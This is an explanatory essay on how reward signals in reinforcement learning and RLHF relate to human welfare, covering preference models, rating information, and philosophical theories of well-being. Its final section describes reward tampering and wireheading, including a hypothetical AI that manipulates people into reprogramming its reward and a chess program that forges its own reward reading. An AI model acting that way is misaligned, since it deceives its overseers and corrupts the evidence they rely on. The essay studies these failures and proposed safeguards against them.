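# Reward as information about people: what feedback signals tell learning systems about human welfare, and what follows when they cannot

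## What is a reward signal, and what can it tell a machine about a person?

A reward signal is a number that a learning system receives after it acts and uses to change how it acts later. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning built around these numbers. The system learns by trial and error which actions bring more reward, without being shown the right action. In a game, the number can come straight from the score. Systems that serve people, like chatbots and recommendation feeds, have no score for how well their users are doing, so developers compute the reward from feedback such as ratings, choices between two answers, clicks, and sometimes bodily measurements. Each of these is a proxy for the user's welfare, meaning a measurable quantity used in its place.

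### The reinforcement learning loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, explains the learning loop with a thermostat that should keep a room near 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature (the state), switches the heater on or off (the action), and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy, the rule that picks an action for each temperature, starts out random, so the room swings between hot and cold. Over many rounds the thermostat shifts towards the actions that led to more reward, until it turns the heater on when the room is cold and keeps it off when the room is warm.

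People use the word "reward" loosely for several parts of this loop. The reward signal is the 1 or 0 that arrives at a given step. The reward function is the rule that produces it, here "within two degrees of 70". The return is the sum of rewards over time, often with later rewards counted for less. If five steps bring 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, the plain return is 3, and with a discount factor of 0.9 per step it is about 2.2. Value is the return the system can expect from a given state onwards. A room at 65°F brings no reward now but can have a high value, because a sensible policy will soon warm it. In the *Introduction* to the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto compare reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgement of how good one's situation is.

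In a later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto call the reward signal "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". They place the reward computation outside the learner because it defines the task and the learner must not be able to change it at will. They also warn against rewarding the wrong thing, since a chess program rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces even if it loses the game.

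The thermostat's reward doesn't measure anything about a person. The developer may have chosen 70°F because most people find it comfortable, but an occupant with a fever could be miserable while the reward stays at 1. Suppose the developer instead gives a reward of 1 whenever the occupant presses a button marked "comfortable". The learning algorithm can stay the same, but the reward now depends on how the occupant feels, as well as on everything else that affects whether people press buttons.

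### Learning a reward from comparisons

Rewarding a system by pressing a button works badly when it needs thousands of hours of practice, because somebody would have to sit beside it throughout. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, avoided this by learning a reward function from a small number of human judgements. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict their picks, and its predictions served as the reward. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula. It is much harder to see whether a conversation left somebody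 better off than to judge a backflip, where the clip shows everything relevant.

Developers of language models adopted the method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a model to follow instructions. Then they show people two replies to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. The usual assumption about these choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s. It gives each reply a hidden score r and sets

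P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assume a 10% chance that a judge answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

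The reward model is typically a language model modified to output a single number. Training adjusts it so that its scores predict the recorded choices. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred reply two points higher and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction. The comparisons therefore cannot determine a zero point, and Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero.

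In the last step, the language model writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the language model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. They need a limit like this because the reward is, as Lambert writes, "at best a proxy objective", and optimizing for it too hard will produce replies that score well but aren't good.

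The thermostat's episode had many steps, whereas in standard RLHF an episode is one prompt and one reply. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, the return equals the reward. What happens to the user afterwards affects the reward only if a judge foresaw it. No person needs to score the replies in this last step. The reward is a prediction of what people would choose, extrapolated from their choices between other replies. RLHF is now one of several stages of training, and developers also use rewards based on a program's check of the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Those rewards indicate whether an answer is right and aren't meant to measure anything about a person.

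*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces some of the method's problems to its origins. The word "reward" comes from the study of animal learning, and the optimisation methods come from control engineering, where a task like minimising energy use has a definite best answer. Human preferences have no such answer to check against, and they change over time. The paper therefore treats a reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate representation of human values.

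The Bradley-Terry formula summarizes people's choices fairly well, though this doesn't show that it captures their welfare. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from anonymous models. The formula gives each model one fixed score, so A's lead over B plus B's lead over C should equal A's lead over C. In 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, the part of the pattern that no set of scores could reproduce was 4.2%, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average. The misfit is statistically significant but small, and pooling different voters and prompts could explain it.

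### How much a rating reveals

A signal carries information about a state if the signal's probabilities differ from one state to another. Seeing the signal should then change an observer's estimate of the state. Take a chatbot whose users are equally likely to be better or worse off after a conversation. Those who are better off give a thumbs-up with probability 0.9. Those who are worse off give one with probability 0.6, perhaps because the chatbot was pleasant company. These figures are only illustrative. In 1,000 conversations they lead one to expect the following:

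| User's state | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better off | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Worse off | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Of the 750 users who gave a thumbs-up, 450 are better off, so a thumbs-up raises the chance that a user is better off from 50% to 60%. Of the 250 who gave a thumbs-down, only 50 are better off, so a thumbs-down lowers that chance to 20%. The thumbs-down is rarer but much more informative, because it shifts the chance by 30 percentage points rather than 10.

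Mutual information puts both cases into one figure. It is the average amount by which seeing the signal R reduces uncertainty about the state S:

I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R).

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For possibilities with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p. An even chance between two states has an entropy of 1 bit. After a thumbs-up, the chance that the user is better off is 60%, which leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty. After a thumbs-down, it is 20%, which leaves 0.722 bits. Thumbs-up are three times as common, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.971 + 0.25 × 0.722, or about 0.909 bits. One rating therefore provides about 0.09 bits, less than a tenth of the 1 bit needed to settle whether the user is better off.

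A high approval rate doesn't mean that ratings carry information about users' welfare. Suppose the chatbot became so agreeable that it got a thumbs-up from 90% of the users it left better off and 90% of those it left worse off. The approval rate would rise from 75% to 90%, but the mutual information between ratings and welfare would fall to zero.

By the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no operation on a signal can increase the information it carries about its source. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) applies this to machine learning: if the data lack some information about the quantity to be predicted, no later step can recover it. A larger reward model or a better training algorithm may use more of the 0.09 bits in a rating, but neither can extract 0.1 bits from it. The limit applies only to the rating, so a system that also reads the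 conversation, or knows a good deal about people in general, can make a better guess about the user.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies the inequality to a chain with two links. What a person wants shapes a judgement, and the judgement shapes the feedback, so the feedback can carry no more information about the want than the weaker link does. Cao derives a minimum error rate from this. Suppose a person is equally likely to want any of M different things, and each calls for a different answer. If the feedback carries at most C bits about the want, any system that relies on it will be wrong with probability at least 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M. With 1,024 possible wants and at most 3 bits, the system will be wrong at least 60% of the time.

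The formula does not include the number of training examples, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome the limit. This conclusion holds only while C stays fixed. Asking one friend ten times about the same hasty impression of whether somebody is better off reveals nothing beyond that impression, but ten friends who each form their own view will usually reveal more than one does.

Xing models judges who choose between replies in haste. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of choosing one reply over another (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) equal the difference in their scores. Xing replaces this difference with η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference a judge would find after careful thought, β is how much attention the judge gives it, and η covers habits such as favouring the longer reply. Votes can then split evenly either because the replies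 are about equally good or because one is much worse in a way judges seldom notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. The standard formula scores both cases as a tie. If judges have no such habits and give the difference no attention, each vote is a coin flip, which is as unpredictable as a vote can be and provides no evidence of quality.

The number of votes needed to tell which reply is better grows as 1/β², so cutting attention to a tenth multiplies it by a hundred. Even unlimited votes on a pair of replies would determine only the total η + βΔ, without separating quality from attention or habit. Xing's model is mathematical, and Xing acknowledges that the Chatbot Arena data do not establish that inattention influenced the votes. But the ambiguity exists even without a theory of attention. A 75% approval rate is consistent with the chatbot above, which leaves half its users better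 off. It is equally consistent with a chatbot that helps nobody but gets a thumbs-up from three in four users out of politeness.

### What a reward of 7 means

Mutual information measures how much can be learned from a signal, but not how to interpret it. If users pressed thumbs-down to approve and thumbs-up to disapprove, a rating would still carry 0.09 bits, but a machine trained to treat thumbs-up as approval would learn to do the opposite of what they wanted.

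*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) applies a distinction from linguistics to reward. Syntax concerns the form of expressions and the rules for combining them, while semantics concerns what they mean. Abel and Ho treat reward as syntax. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing alone. Rewards combine across time and possible outcomes into values, which rank policies from better to worse. The numbers refer to this ranking, which is a preference over ways of behaving.

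Their main support is a classical result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a set of numbers represents a person's preferences over risky options, multiplying them all by a positive constant or adding the same constant to each gives another set that represents the same preferences. A thermostat that runs indefinitely and receives 7 inside the comfortable range and 3 outside it will learn the same behaviour as one that receives 1 and 0. If the reward outside the range were 9, the 7 inside it would work as a penalty.

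Small changes to the numbers can also alter the meaning. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, adds a reward for each day's improvement on the day before. Without a matching penalty for getting slower, the runner earns the most reward by repeatedly slipping back and improving again. A suitable penalty for getting slower restores the original goal. On this account, two reward functions mean the same thing when they rank behaviour in the same way, even if their numbers differ.

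The account explains what makes two rewards equivalent, but leaves open whose preferences the numbers should refer to and whether satisfying those preferences makes anyone's life go better. In RLHF, the preferences are those of the people who compared the replies. If a reward model gives one reply a 7 and another reply to the same prompt a 5, it predicts that such people would choose the first about 88% of the time. The scores do not show that the user who receives the first reply is doing well, or better than another user whose reply scored 5.

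Three questions follow for any system that learns from human feedback. What should the signal measure, given that theories of welfare disagree about whether a good life consists in feeling well, getting what one wants or something else? Can a single number represent a person's welfare when that person has several concerns, or the welfare of many people who disagree? And when no single number can, what do developers and operators owe the people affected?

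## Which state of a person should the signal report?

Even a developer who knew everything about a user would have to decide which facts to reward. Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three kinds. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that people get what they want. Some of them focus on actual preferences and others on informed preferences, because people may want different things once they know more. Objective list theorists think goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement improve a life, and that their value doesn't reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. A reward signal could therefore target pleasure and pain, actual preferences, informed preferences or objective goods. Most work on aligning AI with human values assumes it should target preferences, though Zhi-Xuan and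 colleagues dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024).

Three people illustrate the choice. A smoker enjoys her cigarettes and wants to keep smoking. A marathon runner is in pain three miles from the end and wants to finish. A man with an untreated illness lives in a damp room, stopped wanting anything better long ago, and says he is content.

| Target | Smoker | Runner | Resigned man |
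|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary feeling | Good | Bad | Fairly good |
| Actual preference | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Informed preference | Depends on whether she would still smoke after taking in the risks | Satisfied, unless he is ignoring an injury | Probably unsatisfied |
| Objective list | Some pleasure, but her health suffers | Good, because finishing is an achievement | Bad, because he lacks health and decent housing |

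Clicks and comparisons come closest to recording actual preferences, and by that standard all three people are doing well.

### Feeling, at the time and in memory

Hedonism is attractive mainly because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who got no enjoyment from it. Jeremy Bentham measured the value of an experience by its intensity and duration, so welfare adds up over a life much like an undiscounted return. One objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* is that an oyster with very faint pleasures would then have a better life than any human if it lived long enough. John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures are better in kind than others. Critics answer that the view is no longer hedonism if something besides pleasantness makes those pleasures better.

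Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known objection to hedonism. The machine would give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, and you wouldn't know you were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because people want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. Hedonists can reply that chasing pleasure directly tends to spoil it. People who value activities for their own sake may get more pleasure overall, which would explain why the machine repels them even if only pleasure matters. The encyclopedia entry cautions against dismissing hedonism because of this one case, but the case still shows a weakness in a reward based on feelings. If a chatbot praises a user's bad novel, that user may feel as good as one who wrote an excellent novel, and the reward will be the same as long as the first user never finds out.

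A hedonist would also need the signal to report more than the feeling of the moment, because the runner's pain may lead to weeks of satisfaction and the smoker's pleasure to years of illness. People are bad at reporting afterwards how much pleasure and pain they felt in total.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish several kinds of utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is. It can be measured as instant utility, which the person reports at each moment, or as remembered utility, which is the person's overall judgement later. To show how decision utility and experienced utility can differ, they describe a man with severe amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock every time he uses it. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he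 is indifferent between the toasters, and they have equal decision utility for him despite their very different experienced utility.

They then define total utility, the amount of pleasure or pain an episode really contained, by three rules. Adding a neutral period changes nothing. Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total. Replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole. These rules hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by

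U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t and v is a function that never decreases and gives a neutral moment the value 0. It follows that adding a wholly unpleasant period can't make an episode better.

People sometimes choose to repeat the more painful of two experiences. In one experiment, 32 participants held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one. Of the 21 participants whose pain clearly fell during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial.

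Kahneman and colleagues explain the result with the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and last moments, and largely ignore how long it lasted. On a pain scale from 0 to 14, those 21 participants averaged 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If 8.5 was also their peak pain, the rule gives the short trial a score of 8.5 and the long one (8.5 + 4.4) / 2, or about 6.5. The long trial therefore seems less bad in memory, even though it added half a minute of discomfort to all the pain of the short one.

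Both reports from such a participant are honest. A reward based on pain ratings during the trial would favour the short version, while one based on ratings or choices afterwards would favour the long one. People who compare descriptions of the two versions almost always pick the shorter, so informed preference matches the ratings made during the trial.

The same thing happens in hospitals. Colonoscopy patients in Toronto reported their discomfort every minute and rated the whole procedure later. Their later ratings correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average and only 0.03 with duration, although the procedures varied widely in length, with a mean of 23 minutes. The physicians' ratings showed the same pattern, so asking an expert observer instead of the patient wouldn't have removed the bias.

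Redelmeier and Kahneman then ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the instrument in place briefly after the examination, which was uncomfortable but, for many, less painful than what came before. *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003) reports that these patients rated the pain of the final moments at 1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 in the other group. They rated the unpleasantness of the whole experience at 4.4, against 4.9. About half of all patients came back for another colonoscopy over the following years, and the odds of returning were 41% higher for those who had the longer procedure.

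The patients' memories may be the right target here. The extra time added discomfort, but a patient may live with the memory for years, and a repeat examination can catch a serious disease. Kahneman and colleagues recommend total utility only where somebody has already judged that experience is what matters, and their experiments cover short episodes in which people were passive. A developer could reasonably make that judgement for a pain-management app, but it would be much harder to defend for an app that coaches marathon runners.

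### Choosing, wanting and liking

Economists turned to preferences partly because feelings are private and hard to compare, whereas anyone can observe choices. Desire theories also deal well with the experience machine, because somebody who wants to write a great novel doesn't get what they want by hallucinating that they have written one.

Satisfying more desires doesn't always make a life better. Derek Parfit imagined a free, harmless and highly addictive drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for more of it every morning. Taking it would add thousands of satisfied desires to your life, but you seem to have no reason to start. A system rewarded for each desire it satisfied would have an incentive to create cravings like this. Desire theorists can respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. This helps if the smoker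 wishes she didn't want cigarettes, but not if she is happy to be a smoker.

Choices can also depart from welfare without any craving or mistake. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even when it leaves them worse off. Someone may prefer, all things considered, to spend every weekend caring for a difficult relative, yet be no better off for it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman similarly defines a preference as an overall ranking that takes in everything a person thinks relevant, including duties and other people's interests, so satisfying a preference isn't the same as benefiting the person. Preferences are still good evidence of welfare when people are well informed and are judging what would be best for themselves, but a thumbs-up or a click doesn't show whether those conditions hold.

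Research on addiction suggests that wanting and enjoyment can also occur separately in the brain. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, use "liking" for the pleasure of getting something and "wanting" for the pull to pursue it. Rats, like human infants, show "liking" by licking their lips at sweet tastes. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in key brain regions never ate or pursued any other reward on their own, but they still showed normal "liking" when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food, but they did not appear to enjoy it more. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who also lack dopamine, rate the taste of chocolate milkshakes normally even when they are apathetic about getting them.

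Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the "wanting" system increasingly responsive to cues such as the sight of the drug, while liking may stay the same or decline. They describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and insisted that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A system trained on what they said would have treated the buttons as equally good, whereas one trained on what they pressed would have learned to supply cocaine.

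The distinction between wanting and liking matters for the smoker. Robinson and Berridge mention nicotine as a drug that people often take even though it isn't strongly pleasurable. Her cigarette purchases are evidence that she wants cigarettes but weaker evidence that she enjoys them, and in the case as described we have to rely on her own account for that. The distinction also applies to products, and one trial has since measured wanting and liking separately in users of AI systems.

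The neuroscience is still disputed. Rolls argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that a single specification of a goal explains both the motivation to seek it and the emotion on getting it, and that the dissociation is only apparent. Other researchers doubt that the addiction theory applies to opioids, although Robinson and Berridge (2026) maintain in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* that it does. The cocaine users' presses would still conflict with their reports even if both came from the same brain system.

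### Resignation and the case for an objective list

Informed preference is meant to keep what is attractive about desire theories while correcting for ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since childhood. He could leave the monastery to work as a cook or a gardener, but he chooses to stay because he has no idea what those lives would be like. He might well be happier outside. On the informed version, the best life for him is the one he would want if he knew all the relevant facts other than facts about what is good.

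Even informed desires can be a doubtful guide to what is good for a person. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who understands all her options and wants most to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her, while others take the example as proof that desires can't be what makes a life good. Another objection goes back to Aristotle. People want to write a great novel because they think it is worthwhile, so it seems backwards to say that it is worthwhile because they want to.

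The resigned man raises a different problem, since he may know that better housing exists. Philosophers call preferences like his adaptive, meaning that people have scaled them down to fit what seems possible. Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, traces the idea to Jon Elster, who illustrated it with the fox that can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Sen objected that a person who is hungry, ill and homeless can still score well on happiness or satisfied desire after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". Serene Khader calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, it formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we think the person wouldn't have formed it under better ones. Her definition relies on an idea of flourishing that doesn't come from the person's own desires.

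People's reports of their health can differ widely from their actual health. Sen compared self-reported illness in the United States and two Indian states, Kerala and Bihar. Reported rates were highest in the United States and lowest in Bihar, even though Bihar has much poorer medical services. *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants* shows that Kerala still had India's highest reported rate in 2018, at 294 cases per 1,000 people against 79 nationally. An older population might explain part of that difference. But *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports with diagnostic tests on the same individuals and found that the reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease. Many of these people probably didn't know they were ill, rather than being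 resigned to illness, but a reward based on their reports would be wrong in either case.

Outsiders may also see adaptation where there is none. They may mistake a lack of options for a state of mind, overlook a reasonable trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. Robeyns cites a British study in which teenagers' aspirations, and their choices about staying in education, varied systematically with their earlier disadvantage, but also cites David Clark's conclusion that research in developing countries gives the adaptation argument only limited support. Khader advises practitioners to talk with the people concerned before deciding that their preferences are adaptive, which is difficult for a system that receives only ratings.

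Objective list theories most clearly imply that the resigned man is badly off, because he lacks health and shelter and his contentment doesn't make up for them. Critics usually call these theories elitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. Hybrid theories avoid this by counting knowledge or friendship as a benefit only when the person also enjoys or wants it, but then better housing may not count as a benefit to the resigned man, who has no interest in it. Putting autonomy on the list gives the smoker's decision some weight even if it harms her. A theory of welfare also doesn't directly determine how to treat people, so one can believe that smoking makes her life worse and still think that nobody should interfere.

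Philosophers draw up these lists by reflecting on what seems to make lives better. Hedonists and desire theorists also rely on reflection, so this is not a philosophical weakness specific to lists. It does matter in practice for a reward signal, because users can report their own pain and desires but someone else has to write the list, so the reward will depend on that person's judgement.

### The body's own reward signal

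Brains already compute something like a reward, and this might seem to offer a way around the dispute. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that the brain's reward comes from meeting the body's needs. Homeostasis is the process that keeps variables such as temperature, blood sugar and hydration close to their set points. Drive is the distance between the body's current state H and its set point:

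D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

Here hᵢ is the current value of variable i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m control how steeply drive grows with distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

For a person who is four glasses of water short and has no other needs, setting n = 4 and m = 2 makes drive the square of the shortfall, or 16. The first glass cuts the shortfall to three and drive to 9, for a reward of 7. The next three glasses bring rewards of 5, 3 and 1. A fifth would overshoot the set point and bring a reward of −1. The first glass brings the largest reward because the person is thirstiest then, as experience would suggest.

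Without discounting, the rewards for going from four glasses short to fully hydrated always add up to 16, even if the person gets thirstier first. Discounting makes early relief count for more. Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an animal discounts the future, the behaviour that maximises its discounted rewards also minimises its discounted deviations from the set point, so in their model seeking reward and staying healthy are the same goal.

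This result compares different ways of behaving from the same starting point, so it doesn't mean that a higher return indicates a better life. A person who stays at the set point all day receives no reward, while one who arrives parched and drinks four glasses receives 16. A machine that used these rewards to compare how the two people were doing would rank them the wrong way round. It would do better to compare their drives, because the reward measures only how much a person's condition improved.

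The brain's signal can also be wrong about the body. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that because digestion is slow, the brain estimates the benefit of food and drink from taste and smell. This would explain why animals seek out saccharin, which has no calories. In an earlier experiment that they model, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach. Yet how much they drank before stopping depended on the total amount of water they received by either route. If the theory is right, the brain computes reward from a proxy, which manufacturers of very tasty food can exploit.

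### Should AI be aligned to human reward functions?

In *AI alignment and human reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2021) considers the brain's reward as a target for AI. He starts from the proposal that AI systems should learn what people value, and points out that people value things in several ways. They have desires and preferences, and may also have reward functions. He tests each of these by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

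Butlin defines a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad for the purpose of learning what to value. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact count as positive, and injury and illness as negative. People have to learn to value ice cream, books or a particular friend. The reward function is more basic than these other values, which develop from it and depend on a person's circumstances. This is promising in the case of the resigned man, because although his circumstances have shaped what he wants, illness would presumably still count as negative in his reward function.

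A life high in this kind of reward would contain plenty of food and little physical suffering. If the social rewards require real relationships, it would also contain friends and family. Knowledge and achievement are the goods most likely to be missing, but Butlin notes that psychologists have found an intrinsic motivation to learn, explore and play. Some researchers explain this motivation by suggesting that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If they are right, a high-reward life would also include learning, developing one's abilities, and perhaps achievements such as finishing a marathon.

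Butlin also gives three reasons for doubt. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment, but a living creature must generate its own reward signals from what it perceives. Andrew Barto argues that the learner is therefore better thought of as part of the mind than as the whole organism. On that view, electrical brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life, much like life in Nozick's experience machine. The smoker is a milder example, since nicotine acts directly on the brain's reward circuits.

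The relation between reward and pleasure is also uncertain. If they are the same thing, any sufficiently pleasant life will score highly, including one spent in the machine. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward or one kind of it. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports a discussion between Richard Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas in which pleasure and pain were treated as biological signals that can diverge from reward, as when an athlete endures painful training to achieve a goal. That account fits the athlete well, but it doesn't explain how a learning system could detect reward if feelings aren't a reliable guide to it.

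Butlin's last doubt is whether people have reward functions at all. Reinforcement learning may be a poor model of how people choose. A person may also have several reward functions, since researchers widely accept that the brain uses more than one system to learn what is valuable, and these systems may use different functions. A developer would then have to decide which one to use, and by Butlin's test that requires a prior view of what makes the person's life go well.

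## What changes if a machine treats reward as evidence instead of as its goal?

A learning system can use a reward signal in two ways. It can try to get the highest reward possible, or it can use the reward as evidence of what a person values and pursue that. Suppose the occupant of a heated room presses a button marked "comfortable". One version of the heating system tries to get as many presses as it can. Another uses the presses to estimate which temperatures the occupant likes, and tries to provide them. Both will keep the room comfortable as long as only the occupant can press the button. If the system can tape the button down, the first version gains by doing so, while the second would lose its only source of information about what the occupant likes.

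### Reward signals and actual rewards

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) describes this as a distinction between reward signals and actual rewards, which standard reinforcement learning treats as the same thing. Russell thinks the signal should only report how much actual reward has accumulated, as a bank statement reports a balance. Forging the statement adds no money to the account and leaves the account holder with a less accurate idea of the balance.

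Researchers use the term "wireheading" for a machine taking control of its own reward signal. The word comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to send current into their brains. They pressed it until they collapsed, without stopping to eat or drink. A related term, "reward tampering", covers both changing the rule that computes the reward, such as the code that counts button presses, and feeding that rule false information, such as by taping down the button.

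The Go program AlphaGo can't tamper with its reward, because it can only place stones on a simulated board and the code that decides who has won is beyond its reach. Russell imagines a more capable successor that discovers the computer it runs on and the people outside, and persuades them to reprogram its reward. When people supply the reward themselves, he expects a capable enough reward maximiser to find ways of controlling them. A machine that uses the signal as evidence has no such reason to interfere, because feedback it has forced people to give isn't evidence about their welfare.

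### Value reinforcement learning

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) formalized this idea and found a problem with it. In their model, a person has a utility function that assigns a number to every state of the world, but the machine doesn't know this function. The machine takes an action a, which leads to a state s, and the person gives a reward equal to the utility of s. The machine then reads a number r from its sensor, which is the person's reward unless the machine has interfered with the sensor.

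The machine has two sets of beliefs. B describes what will happen: B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor then reads r. C describes what the person values: C(u) is the prior probability that u is the person's utility function. After reading r in state s, the machine rules out every u that would have given s a different number. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses the action with the highest expected reading:

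V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r.

A value reinforcement learner chooses the action with the highest expected utility, judged by what it will believe after the reading:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s).

Everitt and Hutter prove that these two values are always equal. Every utility function consistent with an observed reward of r assigns the state a utility of exactly r, so the average over those functions is also r. A machine that treats reward as evidence, with no further safeguard, will therefore wirehead just as an ordinary reward learner does.

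One example is a chess program that thinks there is a two-thirds chance the person wants it to win and a one-third chance the person oddly wants it to lose. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. Losing is worth −1 in the first case and 1 in the second, so losing without tampering has an expected value of −1/3. But the program could also lose and tamper with its reward sensor so that it reads 1. A reading of 1 after a loss fits only a person who wants it to lose, so the program would have manufactured evidence that the person is easy to please. It would then be certain that it had done what the person wanted, which gives this plan a value of 1.

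The remedy is to allow only actions that satisfy a consistency condition,

B(r | s) = C(r | s),

for every reading r and every state s the action might lead to. In other words, what the machine expects its sensor to read must match what it expects the person to think. If the program loses and fixes its sensor, it expects a reading of 1 with certainty, but it gives only a one-third chance that the person values the loss at 1. The condition therefore forbids the plan, and the designer doesn't have to list all the ways of tampering with a sensor. For the actions that remain, the value simplifies to

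V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s).

The reading r no longer appears in what the machine maximizes, so the machine gains nothing by controlling it. The machine can still learn from the reading when it arrives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is any, but seeing the milk should.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states. The ordinary learner always chose a state in which a faulty sensor reported the maximum reward. The constrained learner kept to the permitted actions, which under most settings left the sensor intact. The proof covers only one action followed by one reward, and it needs a prior over utility functions that agrees with the machine's forecasts whenever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to construct such a prior reliably. Their theorem also assumes that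 the person's own reward is correct. The constraint would give a chatbot no reason to forge a thumbs-up, but it wouldn't help if flattery had led the user to give a sincere one.

### The written reward as evidence

Developers often write a reward function themselves instead of collecting ratings. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a machine should treat even a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. They describe an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass, but it later encounters lava. Her reward function doesn't mention lava, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight in.

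Inverse reward design asks which intentions would have led Alice to write what she wrote. It assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is how good the robot's behaviour in the test environment would be by the true reward if the robot followed the written one. The number β represents how skilled Alice is at designing rewards. An Alice who dreads lava and an Alice who doesn't mind it would both have been happy with the robot's behaviour on dirt and grass. What she wrote is therefore no evidence either way, and the robot should remain unsure about lava.

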